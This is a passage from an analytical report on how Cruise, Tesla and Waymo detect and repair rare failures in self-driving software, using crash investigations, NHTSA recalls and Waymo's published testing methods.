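The software classified and tracked the pedestrian correctly until the first impact, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate that she would enter the car's lane as a contributing factor. The Continuous Learning Machine could in principle have collected this error, because she ended up far from her predicted path. However, the software tracked her only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, so the record of where she went had gaps.

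Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allows two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, but only 2.9 seconds were available. Exponent also says the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first impact. That claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation, in which a brake request 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. Software that began braking when the Nissan struck her would have started about two seconds earlier than necessary. The car actually braked so late that it slowed by only half a mile an hour before contact.

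The car's next mistake was to classify a frontal impact as a side impact. Its collision detector inferred the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. The lidar had detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg bent towards the neighbouring lane, so the detector placed her beside the car. The car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

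The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop and the car moved off. The software had trouble recognising her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference at this stage because its collision rules treated all non-vehicle objects the same way. Training the classifier on more pictures of people lying in the road would therefore not have corrected the map or the collision rules.

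A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs while the car dragged her. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because one of its rear wheels was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. It could otherwise have gone farther. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's cars would travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

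The system thus detected a collision but did not recognize the emergency, and its response was unsafe. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In ISO 21448's terms, the design was insufficient, and a person lying low in front of the car was part of the triggering condition.

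Remote assistance did not prevent the dragging either. Cruise told California officials that the car had moved on its own and that remote staff gave input only after it stopped. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote operator could "see and hear the bumps". But Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

### Who found the failure, and who heard about it

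Cruise's own people discovered the failure, but only after it had injured a pedestrian. A contractor at the scene saw signs that night that the car had dragged her. At 3.45 the next morning, an engineer studying data from the remote assistance centre told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian beneath it. The car's video could have shown this sooner. An automatic trigger worked as intended, and Cruise's upload system gave the crash recording high priority and had it ready at 2.14 a.m. But the system notified nobody until it had processed the rest of the car's data, at 6.28, so the recording went unseen for four hours.

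More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. The briefing teams planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. In the meeting with NHTSA, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The team's prepared answers included "we have not identified a fault in AV response".

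Officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also left their meeting unaware that the car had moved again. They later said the footage had ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who attended disagreed, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. City officials saw the full video without interruption that afternoon. They noticed the second movement, which Cruise again had not mentioned, and asked about it.

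Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were incomplete too. The agency requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports and included it only in a third, on 3 November. A researcher relying on the first two would have read about a crash caused by a human driver and found nothing for Cruise to fix. Hours after senior staff knew otherwise, Cruise was also still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately.

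Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and says the evidence does not establish that employees meant to mislead regulators. That finding deserves some caution because Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and the firm did not interview the regulators. The engineer Dan Luu argues that such behaviour is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. If he is right, other developers' accounts of what their fleets have learned deserve the same caution.

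Outsiders who cannot inspect a learning loop have to rely on the company's account of what it finds. In October 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, based on two crash reports that Cruise had filed and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The published copy of Exponent's analysis redacts many of the rules for responding to a collision. Readers can see that the car pulled over after a side impact in this crash, but they cannot check which other impacts would have made it pull over.

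### A repair without a road test

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a quick fix for detecting pedestrians, including any underneath a car. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Driverless cars with the fault stayed on the road for another three weeks. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused driverless service everywhere two days later.

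By then Cruise had searched its past driving data and run simulations to find out how often the fault could cause harm. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 2 November estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. If the rate were one per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such crash in five million would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. At one per 100 million miles, it would be about 5 per cent. The crash was therefore more likely if the higher rate is correct, though a single crash is not enough to establish the rate.

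Even a very rare event matters to a large fleet. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Assuming, for illustration, that each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years.

Cruise's remedy was to update the collision detector. The company said that with the new software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, this claim covers only one known event. In the recall report, Cruise did not explain how the update changed the detector's decisions or say whether the company had corrected the map.

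Road testing could not fill this gap. By the earlier 3/n rule, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without a repeat to show that the rate was below one in 10 million miles, and 300 million to show that it was below one in 100 million. Cruise installed the update only on its human-supervised test cars and promised to add it to the driverless fleet before service resumed. Supervised driving also stopped for a time and restarted on 14 May 2024, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). A supervisor would probably take control after the car hit someone, so those miles could show little about how the software would respond alone. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, before the update had been tested on a large scale.

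It is also unknown whether the fix would have worked in similar situations. Cruise simulated comparable circumstances to estimate the risk, but its recall report doesn't give results for the repaired software in those simulations. Useful tests would have included a cyclist who falls under the bumper, or a person the lidar cannot detect at all. They would also have needed to cover minor collisions, because a car that stays where it is after one can block traffic.

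## Tesla: fleet data collection and the low-visibility investigation

Cruise took its training labels from what other road users did next. Tesla, whose customers drive millions of cars with cameras, can also learn from what the driver does. Most public evidence of how well this works comes from Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes on city streets and highways, while Autopilot combines lane-keeping with cruise control. A human must watch the road with either system. Tesla also runs a driverless taxi service, which has a much shorter record.

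### The data engine

Tesla's engineers call their learning loop the "data engine". It starts with a known weakness, such as a model that loses track of the car ahead in heavy spray. Engineers write a trigger for similar moments and send it to customers' cars, which save matching clips for upload. Tesla retrains the model on these clips, tests the new version in the fleet, and repeats the process for any mistakes that remain.

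Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described one such project at the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2021. Tesla wanted its cameras to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles well enough to do without radar, which sometimes made cars brake for harmless things such as bridges. Its engineers wrote 221 triggers. One fired when camera and radar disagreed, and another when a car seemed to be accelerating with its brake lights on. After seven rounds of testing in the fleet, the engineers had a million clips of about ten seconds each, containing six billion labelled objects and taking up 1.5 petabytes.

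Software did most of the labelling. A car's software has to interpret a scene as it unfolds, but the labelling program on Tesla's servers has the whole clip and can use later images to correct its labels for earlier ones. If dust hides a lorry for two seconds, the program can infer the lorry's position from its path before and after. It can also use models too large to run in a car.

Tesla also used fleet data to address poor visibility. At the company's AI Day in August 2021, the engineer Ashok Elluswamy showed a clip of a truck dumping snow onto a Tesla, whose software then lost track of the vehicle ahead. Tesla collected similar clips from its fleet, and its labelling software processed 10,000 of them within a week, a task that Elluswamy said would have taken people months.

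Tesla tests a new model in what it calls shadow mode. The model runs in a customer's car and receives the camera images but does not control the car. Software compares the model's output with what the driver does. If the driver brakes when the model would have kept going, the car can save a video clip.

Shadow mode is safe because the new model cannot affect the car, but this also limits what the test can show. Suppose a model has a slight bias that would make the car drift left by 10 centimetres a second. In shadow mode the driver keeps the car centred, so the model always starts from a good position and its error looks trivial. If the same model were steering, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds.

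In October 2025 Elluswamy, by then in charge of Tesla's AI software, said the fleet could supply 500 years of driving data every day. The million clips from 2021 total about 116 days of driving, or 0.06 per cent of that daily supply. Tesla can therefore use only a tiny fraction of the data, and the fleet's value depends on whether the triggers select the right moments.

Tesla also says that FSD is far safer than human driving. Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind that claim "weak and misleading" in a June letter to NHTSA that relied on a Reuters investigation. Even a sound comparison of crash rates would not show whether the data engine had found the system's dangerous gaps.

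### What drivers reveal and what they miss

When a driver takes over from FSD, engineers can use the moment of the takeover to find where to look and the driver's action as an example of a better response. This works well for a visible error that an attentive driver has time to correct, such as a car that fails to slow for a red light, even if the driver does not know why the software failed.

But drivers also take over because they want to change lanes sooner or are in a hurry. As an invented example, suppose FSD makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles and drivers correct 99 of them. If they also take over 20,000 times for other reasons, only about one takeover in 200 corrects a dangerous error. Engineers need a way to find those takeovers, and a trigger that requires hard braking would miss the errors that drivers corrected gently.

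Other errors produce no takeover. An inattentive driver may not notice a problem, and an attentive one may see nothing wrong if the car passes a cyclist too closely without touching her. If most drivers roll through stop signs, a model that does the same will also match their behavior in shadow mode, and the comparison will flag a model that stops properly.

Poor visibility is particularly difficult because low sun can dazzle the driver and the cameras at the same time. A new model in shadow mode uses the same cameras as the current one, so both may miss the same pedestrian. If the driver misses the pedestrian too, there is no disagreement to set off a trigger before the crash. Radar could have provided an independent measurement, but cars without it can no longer use disagreement between camera and radar as a trigger.

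### Can the system tell that its cameras see badly?

Glare, fog and dust are ordinary driving conditions and, in ISO 21448 terms, known triggering conditions. The car needs to detect how much they have reduced its view. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might not help, because a foggy image can resemble many in the training data and still hide a stopped vehicle.

Tesla has a separate system meant to recognise when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed this system, which NHTSA calls a "degradation detection system", when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and installed it through a software update.

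NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the other three crashes involved Model 3s. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's replies, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had collected snow clips in 2021 to correct the same kind of error, losing track of the vehicle ahead. The crashes suggest that the improvement did not carry over reliably to later software and other kinds of poor visibility.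 They don't prove that the clips were useless at the time, because Tesla has since replaced much of the software.

A late warning is of little use, as a simple calculation shows. If a car travels at speed v, the driver takes time t to react and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, the distance needed to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second) needs about 133 metres to stop if the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who cannot see a stationary obstacle would need the warning at least 4.6 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed. A driver who has been relying on the system might take longer to react. The system could gain time by slowing the car as soon as its cameras' view deteriorates, but NHTSA has not published how FSD controlled its speed before these crashes.

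Nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because it may have warned many other drivers in time, and successful warnings don't lead to crash reports. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage driven with FSD and with other modes since July 2024, so that the crashes can be compared with the distance driven. Calculating the detector's failure rate would also require knowing how often cars encountered poor visibility, which can't be determined from mileage alone.

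### Who found the problem, and what Tesla changed

A reported death, rather than Tesla's learning loop, seems to have prompted the update to the detector. NHTSA records that Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the agency. Tesla may have studied poor visibility earlier for other reasons.

Tesla also told the agency that limits in its internal data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. This is a serious weakness for a company whose main claim is that it can learn from its fleet. Engineers can use a trigger to collect thousands of clips of spray, but they also need to find the crashes in which spray played a part.

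According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. "Affected" could mean anything from an earlier warning to no crash. The update apparently would have made no difference in the other six, so most of the known failures still have no remedy.

Tesla claimed a bigger advance on an earnings call in April 2025. It said a technique it called direct photon counting eliminated the degradation caused by glare. Cameras usually process raw sensor measurements into an image that looks good to people, which can discard detail in very bright or dark areas. A model that works from the raw measurements can use that detail. But when glare completely saturates a sensor, no detail is left to recover, and the technique cannot restore light that fog or dust has scattered. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update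 or which cars had it.

NHTSA closed the preliminary investigation that month and replaced it with an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains. In July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions FSD cannot recognise, how long it takes to recognise the others, and how long it takes to alert the driver. The answers would test the detection claim far better than a count of crashes.

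NHTSA also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects the request with Tesla's decision to remove radar. The document is not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* (2026) cautions that the title could be literal, ironic or about one specific technical scenario. The title alone does not establish that Tesla considered the removal a mistake.

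Two other requests concern whether updates have made anything worse. NHTSA asked Tesla to define "regressions," a performance measure often used in its internal documents, and to provide comparisons between software versions. According to Playtech, the agency also wants Tesla to justify changing its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the sound. These changes make false alarms less annoying, but they also make drivers more likely to overlook a valid alert.

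The original deadline was 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, the radar document, regressions and the individual crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall decision since then. When the engineering analysis began, Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more incidents that might be related. NHTSA was also investigating 58 incidents in which FSD had allegedly broken traffic rules, for example by running red lights, and had a separate investigation into how Tesla reports crashes.

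### Whether other repairs held

The Autopilot recall of December 2023 provides a finished repair whose effect can be checked. Tesla issued the recall because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla filed the recall after two months of meetings with the agency, so a regulator's investigation preceded this repair too.

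Tesla's remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- an optional setting that lets the driver turn Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk and makes it switch off completely if the driver overrides the steering
- stricter checks on attention near traffic lights and signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
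- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger, higher alerts on the screens of the Model 3 and Model Y

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query on Tesla's Autopilot to investigate whether the recall remedy was adequate. By then it had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and six involved a loss of control on a slippery road. NHTSA has since opened another recall query into Waymo's software for handling stopped school buses, CBT News reports.

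The remaining five crashes show how the repair could fail even when Tesla had installed it. If a driver accidentally overrode the steering, Autopilot stopped steering but left cruise control on. The car kept its speed, so the driver might not realise that nobody was steering. The optional setting switched off both functions, so the car slowed noticeably. But the setting was off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update, and drivers could turn it on or off, even while driving. NHTSA has not said whether it was on in any of these crashes.

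The agency also tested cars before and after the remedy with the camera obscured and found no difference in when the driver warnings began. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring too, so a test of the original remedy might not apply to the version in use. Tesla also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes but did not include them in the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) says the agency will consider why as part of its query.

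The remedy did not prevent every crash of the kinds it was meant to address, since 20 still occurred. Measuring how much it helped also requires the number of miles driven. The remedy halved the risk if the same cars would have had 40 such crashes over the same distance without it, but had no effect if they would have had 20. NHTSA requested the mileage needed for this comparison but does not appear to have published a conclusion.

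By January 2026 Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a visit to a workshop could match that rate. Updating cars remotely is an advantage when the fix works, but it spreads an inadequate fix just as quickly.

A different Tesla repair seems to have worked well. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating 695,000 cars that sometimes braked unexpectedly, and Tesla released an update that year to address the problem. Reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). The agency closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected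 braking* (2026). So large a fall is unlikely to be due only to owners becoming less inclined to complain, though that may have contributed. The figures don't show whether the cars also became slower to brake for real hazards.

Tesla also improved its detection of blocked cameras in Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026 after Tesla's updates had addressed obstacles, blocked cameras and errors from snow and condensation. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* notes that the incidents were mostly at low speed and caused no reported injuries. Success with Summon is weak evidence for FSD, because a car with a snowy lens can stay parked, whereas a car on a highway has to detect sudden glare within seconds and still needs someone to drive it.

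### The driverless service

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee monitoring each car from inside. As with Cruise's supervised driving, those miles are weaker evidence than miles driven without a monitor. Before the launch, Tesla tested the service with its own employees as riders in supervised cars. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* quotes Tesla's April 2025 figures of more than 1,500 trips and 15,000 miles for these tests. Even if the software had made no dangerous errors in 15,000 miles, its true rate of such errors could have been as high as one per 5,000 miles, by the 3/n rule.

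The service has since grown. In September 2026 Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas and also offered rides in Florida, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*. Forty-five of the registered vehicles were Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. The registration figures do not show how many of the vehicles carried passengers or how far they drove.

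Tesla filed robotaxi crash reports with NHTSA in 2025 but redacted the descriptions of what happened. From these reports, outsiders may learn the date and city of a crash but not whether the robotaxi drove into a parked car or another driver hit it from behind. They therefore cannot tell whether the software recognised the hazard or whether a later update fixed the same fault.

Tesla also redacts details of driver-assistance crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted details. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the low-visibility investigation were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

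Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency is reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in active school zones, which are a familiar situation. The claim is still unproven. NHTSA estimates the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

NHTSA opened a separate inquiry on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how Tesla certified that a car without manual controls meets federal safety standards. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the agency had not approved the design in advance. The inquiry did not result from a crash, and it concerns compliance with equipment standards more than how well the car drives.

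The low-visibility investigation covers only FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised), so its findings do not establish that the robotaxis have the same fault. But poor visibility is a harder problem for a driverless car, because there is no driver to warn. The software must detect when its cameras' view is impaired, slow down in time and find a safe place to stop. Tesla has not published how often its robotaxis have had to do this, or how often they succeeded.

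## Waymo: the company's process for finding and fixing rare situations

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Several papers by its employees describe how the company looks for dangerous situations, decides when software is ready and handles problems that emerge later. The papers mostly explain methods, but the few results they contain, along with three early recalls, let outsiders check parts of the process.

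### Preparing a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a process that starts with hazard analysis. Engineers work out how the system could cause harm and set requirements to prevent it. Among other techniques, they use system-theoretic process analysis to look for dangerous interactions between components, including cases where no component has failed. The Cruise crash of October 2023 involved roughly this kind of interaction, between a collision detector, a rule for pulling over and a mislabelled map.

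Hazard analysis can only cover dangers that people think of, so Waymo also tests its software on scenarios. Some come from recordings of public roads or a closed course, and engineers build others entirely in simulation. Webb and colleagues use "edge case" in a narrower sense than most writers, for a scenario in which one parameter has an extreme value. This definition suits a test library, because engineers can raise the speed of a simulated car until the software fails. But they can vary only the parameters they have listed, and changing another car's speed will not produce a scenario with a chain across a driveway.

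Waymo uses simulated deployments to look for problems that its chosen scenarios miss. Engineers estimate how a software version would have performed without a human driver, either by running it on old recordings or by putting it on the road with a test driver. On the road, they simulate only what would have happened after the test driver took over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every real contact and every contact that these "what if" simulations predicted. Because Waymo's software steers until the takeover, the road tests can reveal the gradual drift that Tesla's shadow mode misses.

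Predicting what other people would have done is harder. Suppose a test driver brakes for a cyclist who has swerved into the lane. In the simulation the car keeps going, and whether it hits her depends partly on how the simulated cyclist reacts. If the model makes her too alert, the simulation can miss a collision that would have happened. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the actions of pedestrians and cyclists adds uncertainty.

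Waymo combines these results in a safety case. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) set the safety case's goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk but requires the company to define how much is acceptable. They divide hazards into those arising from the system's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service, including remote assistance. They call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper".

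In June, Waymo (2025) announced another paper on the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to judge whether the software is ready, and who decides. Criteria fixed in advance make it harder for a company to excuse a bad result, but an outsider would also need the thresholds and scores to check a particular release. Webb and colleagues described the specific scenarios and metrics of Waymo's collision avoidance tests as proprietary.

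### Collision avoidance testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of any one method. The method tests how the Waymo car responds when another road user starts a conflict by doing something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car must brake or swerve urgently. It assumes that the car's equipment is working.

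Engineers first describe conflicts in a structured language that covers the type of road user, its starting point and destination, the manoeuvre, the traffic controls and the road layout. They combine these elements systematically and discard combinations that cannot cause a conflict or that fall outside the ODD. They then add complications such as a blocked view, a steep hill or low sun. To look for gaps, they compare the resulting scenarios with police crash databases, video from studies of ordinary drivers, dashcam footage and recordings from Waymo's own cars.

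When Waymo prepared to remove the human drivers from its cars in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it started with the scenarios it had used around suburban Chandler, Arizona. Its recordings from the new areas contained eight to nine times as many pedestrians as those from Chandler. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. Engineers therefore added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd into the car's path. They also added scenarios in which a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

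The team stages many of these scenes on a test track, with mannequins where using people would be too dangerous. Engineers then build simulations from the sensor recordings, and can change the speeds or positions of other road users to make a collision more likely. They create scenes entirely in software when staging them on a track would be unsafe or impractical, as with conflicts at high speed or with light rail.

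Waymo compares its software with a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model's response time is

RT = a + b·r

where r is how long the surprise takes to develop. A child who runs out from behind a van is an obvious danger almost at once, whereas a car that drifts slowly across a lane line takes longer to become one. Waymo chose a smaller a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the simulated driver faster and the test stricter. At 30 mph, for example, reacting 0.2 seconds sooner leaves another 2.7 metres for braking.

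The simulated driver also has an advantage that no real driver has, because the simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best. Kusano and colleagues cite earlier Waymo research on reconstructed fatal crashes, in which this model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when responding to someone else's mistake. But they do not publish the values of *a*, so readers cannot tell exactly how demanding the comparison is.

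Waymo sorts the scenarios into groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. To pass, its software must do at least as well as the simulated driver in every group g:

C_W(g) ≤ C_R(g) and S_W(g) ≤ S_R(g)

Here C is the number of collisions and S is the number of serious-injury events. W stands for Waymo's software and R for the reference driver. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of a serious injury is at least 5 per cent. The threshold is 10 per cent for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians.

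The evaluation for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48 per cent of the scenarios involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries. They do not give the number of collisions in each group, so readers cannot tell how wide the margin was.

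Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists, but it can still hide weaknesses within a group. The average group has about 370 scenarios. If the reference driver crashes in 60 of them, Waymo's software can also crash in 60 and pass, even if 20 of its crashes occur in scenarios that the reference driver handles safely. Kusano and colleagues accept this because they consider it unrealistic to outperform the reference driver in every variation.

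The test also leaves out what happens after the first conflict. If the car swerves into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian, the method does not estimate the risk that a third road user will hit it there. Its two counts also exclude what the car does after a collision, so they would not have measured how far the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian.

All of this depends on the simulator. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, the collision score for each group of scenarios usually varied by no more than 1.5 per cent of the number of scenarios in the group. Before each driverless launch, engineers also repeat about 70 scenarios on a track and check that the simulator predicts at least as many collisions as occur there. The track tests use soft targets such as mannequins, so they do not directly check simulated crashes between vehicles at speed.

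Regressions can be hard to identify, as one comparison between software versions shows. In a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, the new version had more collisions than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close by, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the software still met the criterion. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that a worse score can lead to a review without stopping a release.

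### Does the scenario database converge?

Kusano and colleagues claim that repeated searching produces a database that "converges to a representative set" of these conflicts for a given ODD. If this is true, a developer could argue that few kinds of surprise remain undiscovered.

The main evidence is a review of 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by test drivers. Another road user had started the conflict in all of them. Waymo's scenario database already covered 313 of the collisions. The other 106, or 25 per cent, prompted Waymo to add scenarios, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways.

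The review shows that feedback from road testing works, since engineers found gaps and added to the database. If the 419 events were a random sample, the true share of uncovered events at the time of the review was probably between 21 and 29 per cent. One batch cannot show convergence, however. Waymo would need to review later batches in the same way and find that the share kept falling, say from 25 per cent to 10 and then to 3.

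Even one batch could reveal more if Waymo published how often each new kind of event occurred. A standard estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen:

P(new) ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of events reviewed and f₁ is the number of previously uncovered kinds that occurred exactly once. If all 106 events were different, the estimate is 106/419, or 25 per cent, so adding them to the database would hardly have reduced the chance of another surprise. If they belonged to 20 kinds that each occurred several times, the estimate falls to zero. The cluster of cars leaving parking spaces suggests that some of the gaps were of the second, more easily filled sort. But the answer also depends on how finely engineers divide the kinds. They could treat all 46 as one kind or as 46.

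"Representative" has a limited meaning here too, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The database might cover most kinds of conflict without reflecting real traffic, and the results cannot predict a crash rate. The operational design domain (ODD) also changes over time. The 2022 evaluation excluded freeways, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that could drive into freeway construction zones at speed.

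The database's most important limit is that it includes only conflicts that other road users start, so even a complete set would omit a gate across an empty road. Waymo also concentrates on scenarios difficult enough to separate a faster human driver from a slower one, and has no reason to add many that any attentive person would handle. Kusano and colleagues leave mistakes in easy situations to hazard analysis, simulated deployments and other methods, for which they publish no comparable results. Waymo's early recalls mostly concerned mistakes in these easier situations.

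### Who handles problems after a release

Waymo's Field Safety Program collects possible safety problems from employees, passengers, the public and suppliers. According to Webb and colleagues, engineers are on call at all hours to review urgent problems and can stop all or part of the fleet from operating. A committee with members from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams directs the analysis and decides whether the company needs to act. In recall filings, Waymo calls this group the Field Safety Committee.

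The Safety Board, made up of senior executives from safety, engineering and product, resolves issues that reach it and decides whether to file a recall. One later recall from this process, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned cars that moved off before a stopped school bus had finished signalling.

Because the programme accepts reports from so many people, readers cannot tell who first noticed a problem it is said to have "identified". It may have been an engineer who found it in fleet data or a passenger who complained after a collision.

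### Three early recalls

The dates below come from Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA. For gates and chains, the first collision is the earliest one NHTSA cited.

| | Towed pickup | Utility pole | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collision | 11 December 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 4 December 2022 |
| Release of repaired software begins | 20 December 2023 | 29 May 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
| Whole fleet has the remedy | 12 January 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
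| Safety Board decides on recall | 7 February 2024 | 5 June 2024 | 1 May 2025 |
| Vehicles covered | 444 | 672 | 1,212 |

In each case, Waymo began updating its cars before the board decided on a recall, so the recall date is a poor guide to how quickly the company responded.

A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup at low relative speed. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software had incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move. A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the tow truck, but this one stayed at an angle.

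The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. The two collisions show unusually clearly how long a fleet takes to learn. Waymo released a fix in nine days, which is quick for a software change, but preventing the second collision would have required warning nearby cars within minutes. On-call engineers can restrict the fleet, but Waymo did not say in the filing whether they knew about the first collision in time.

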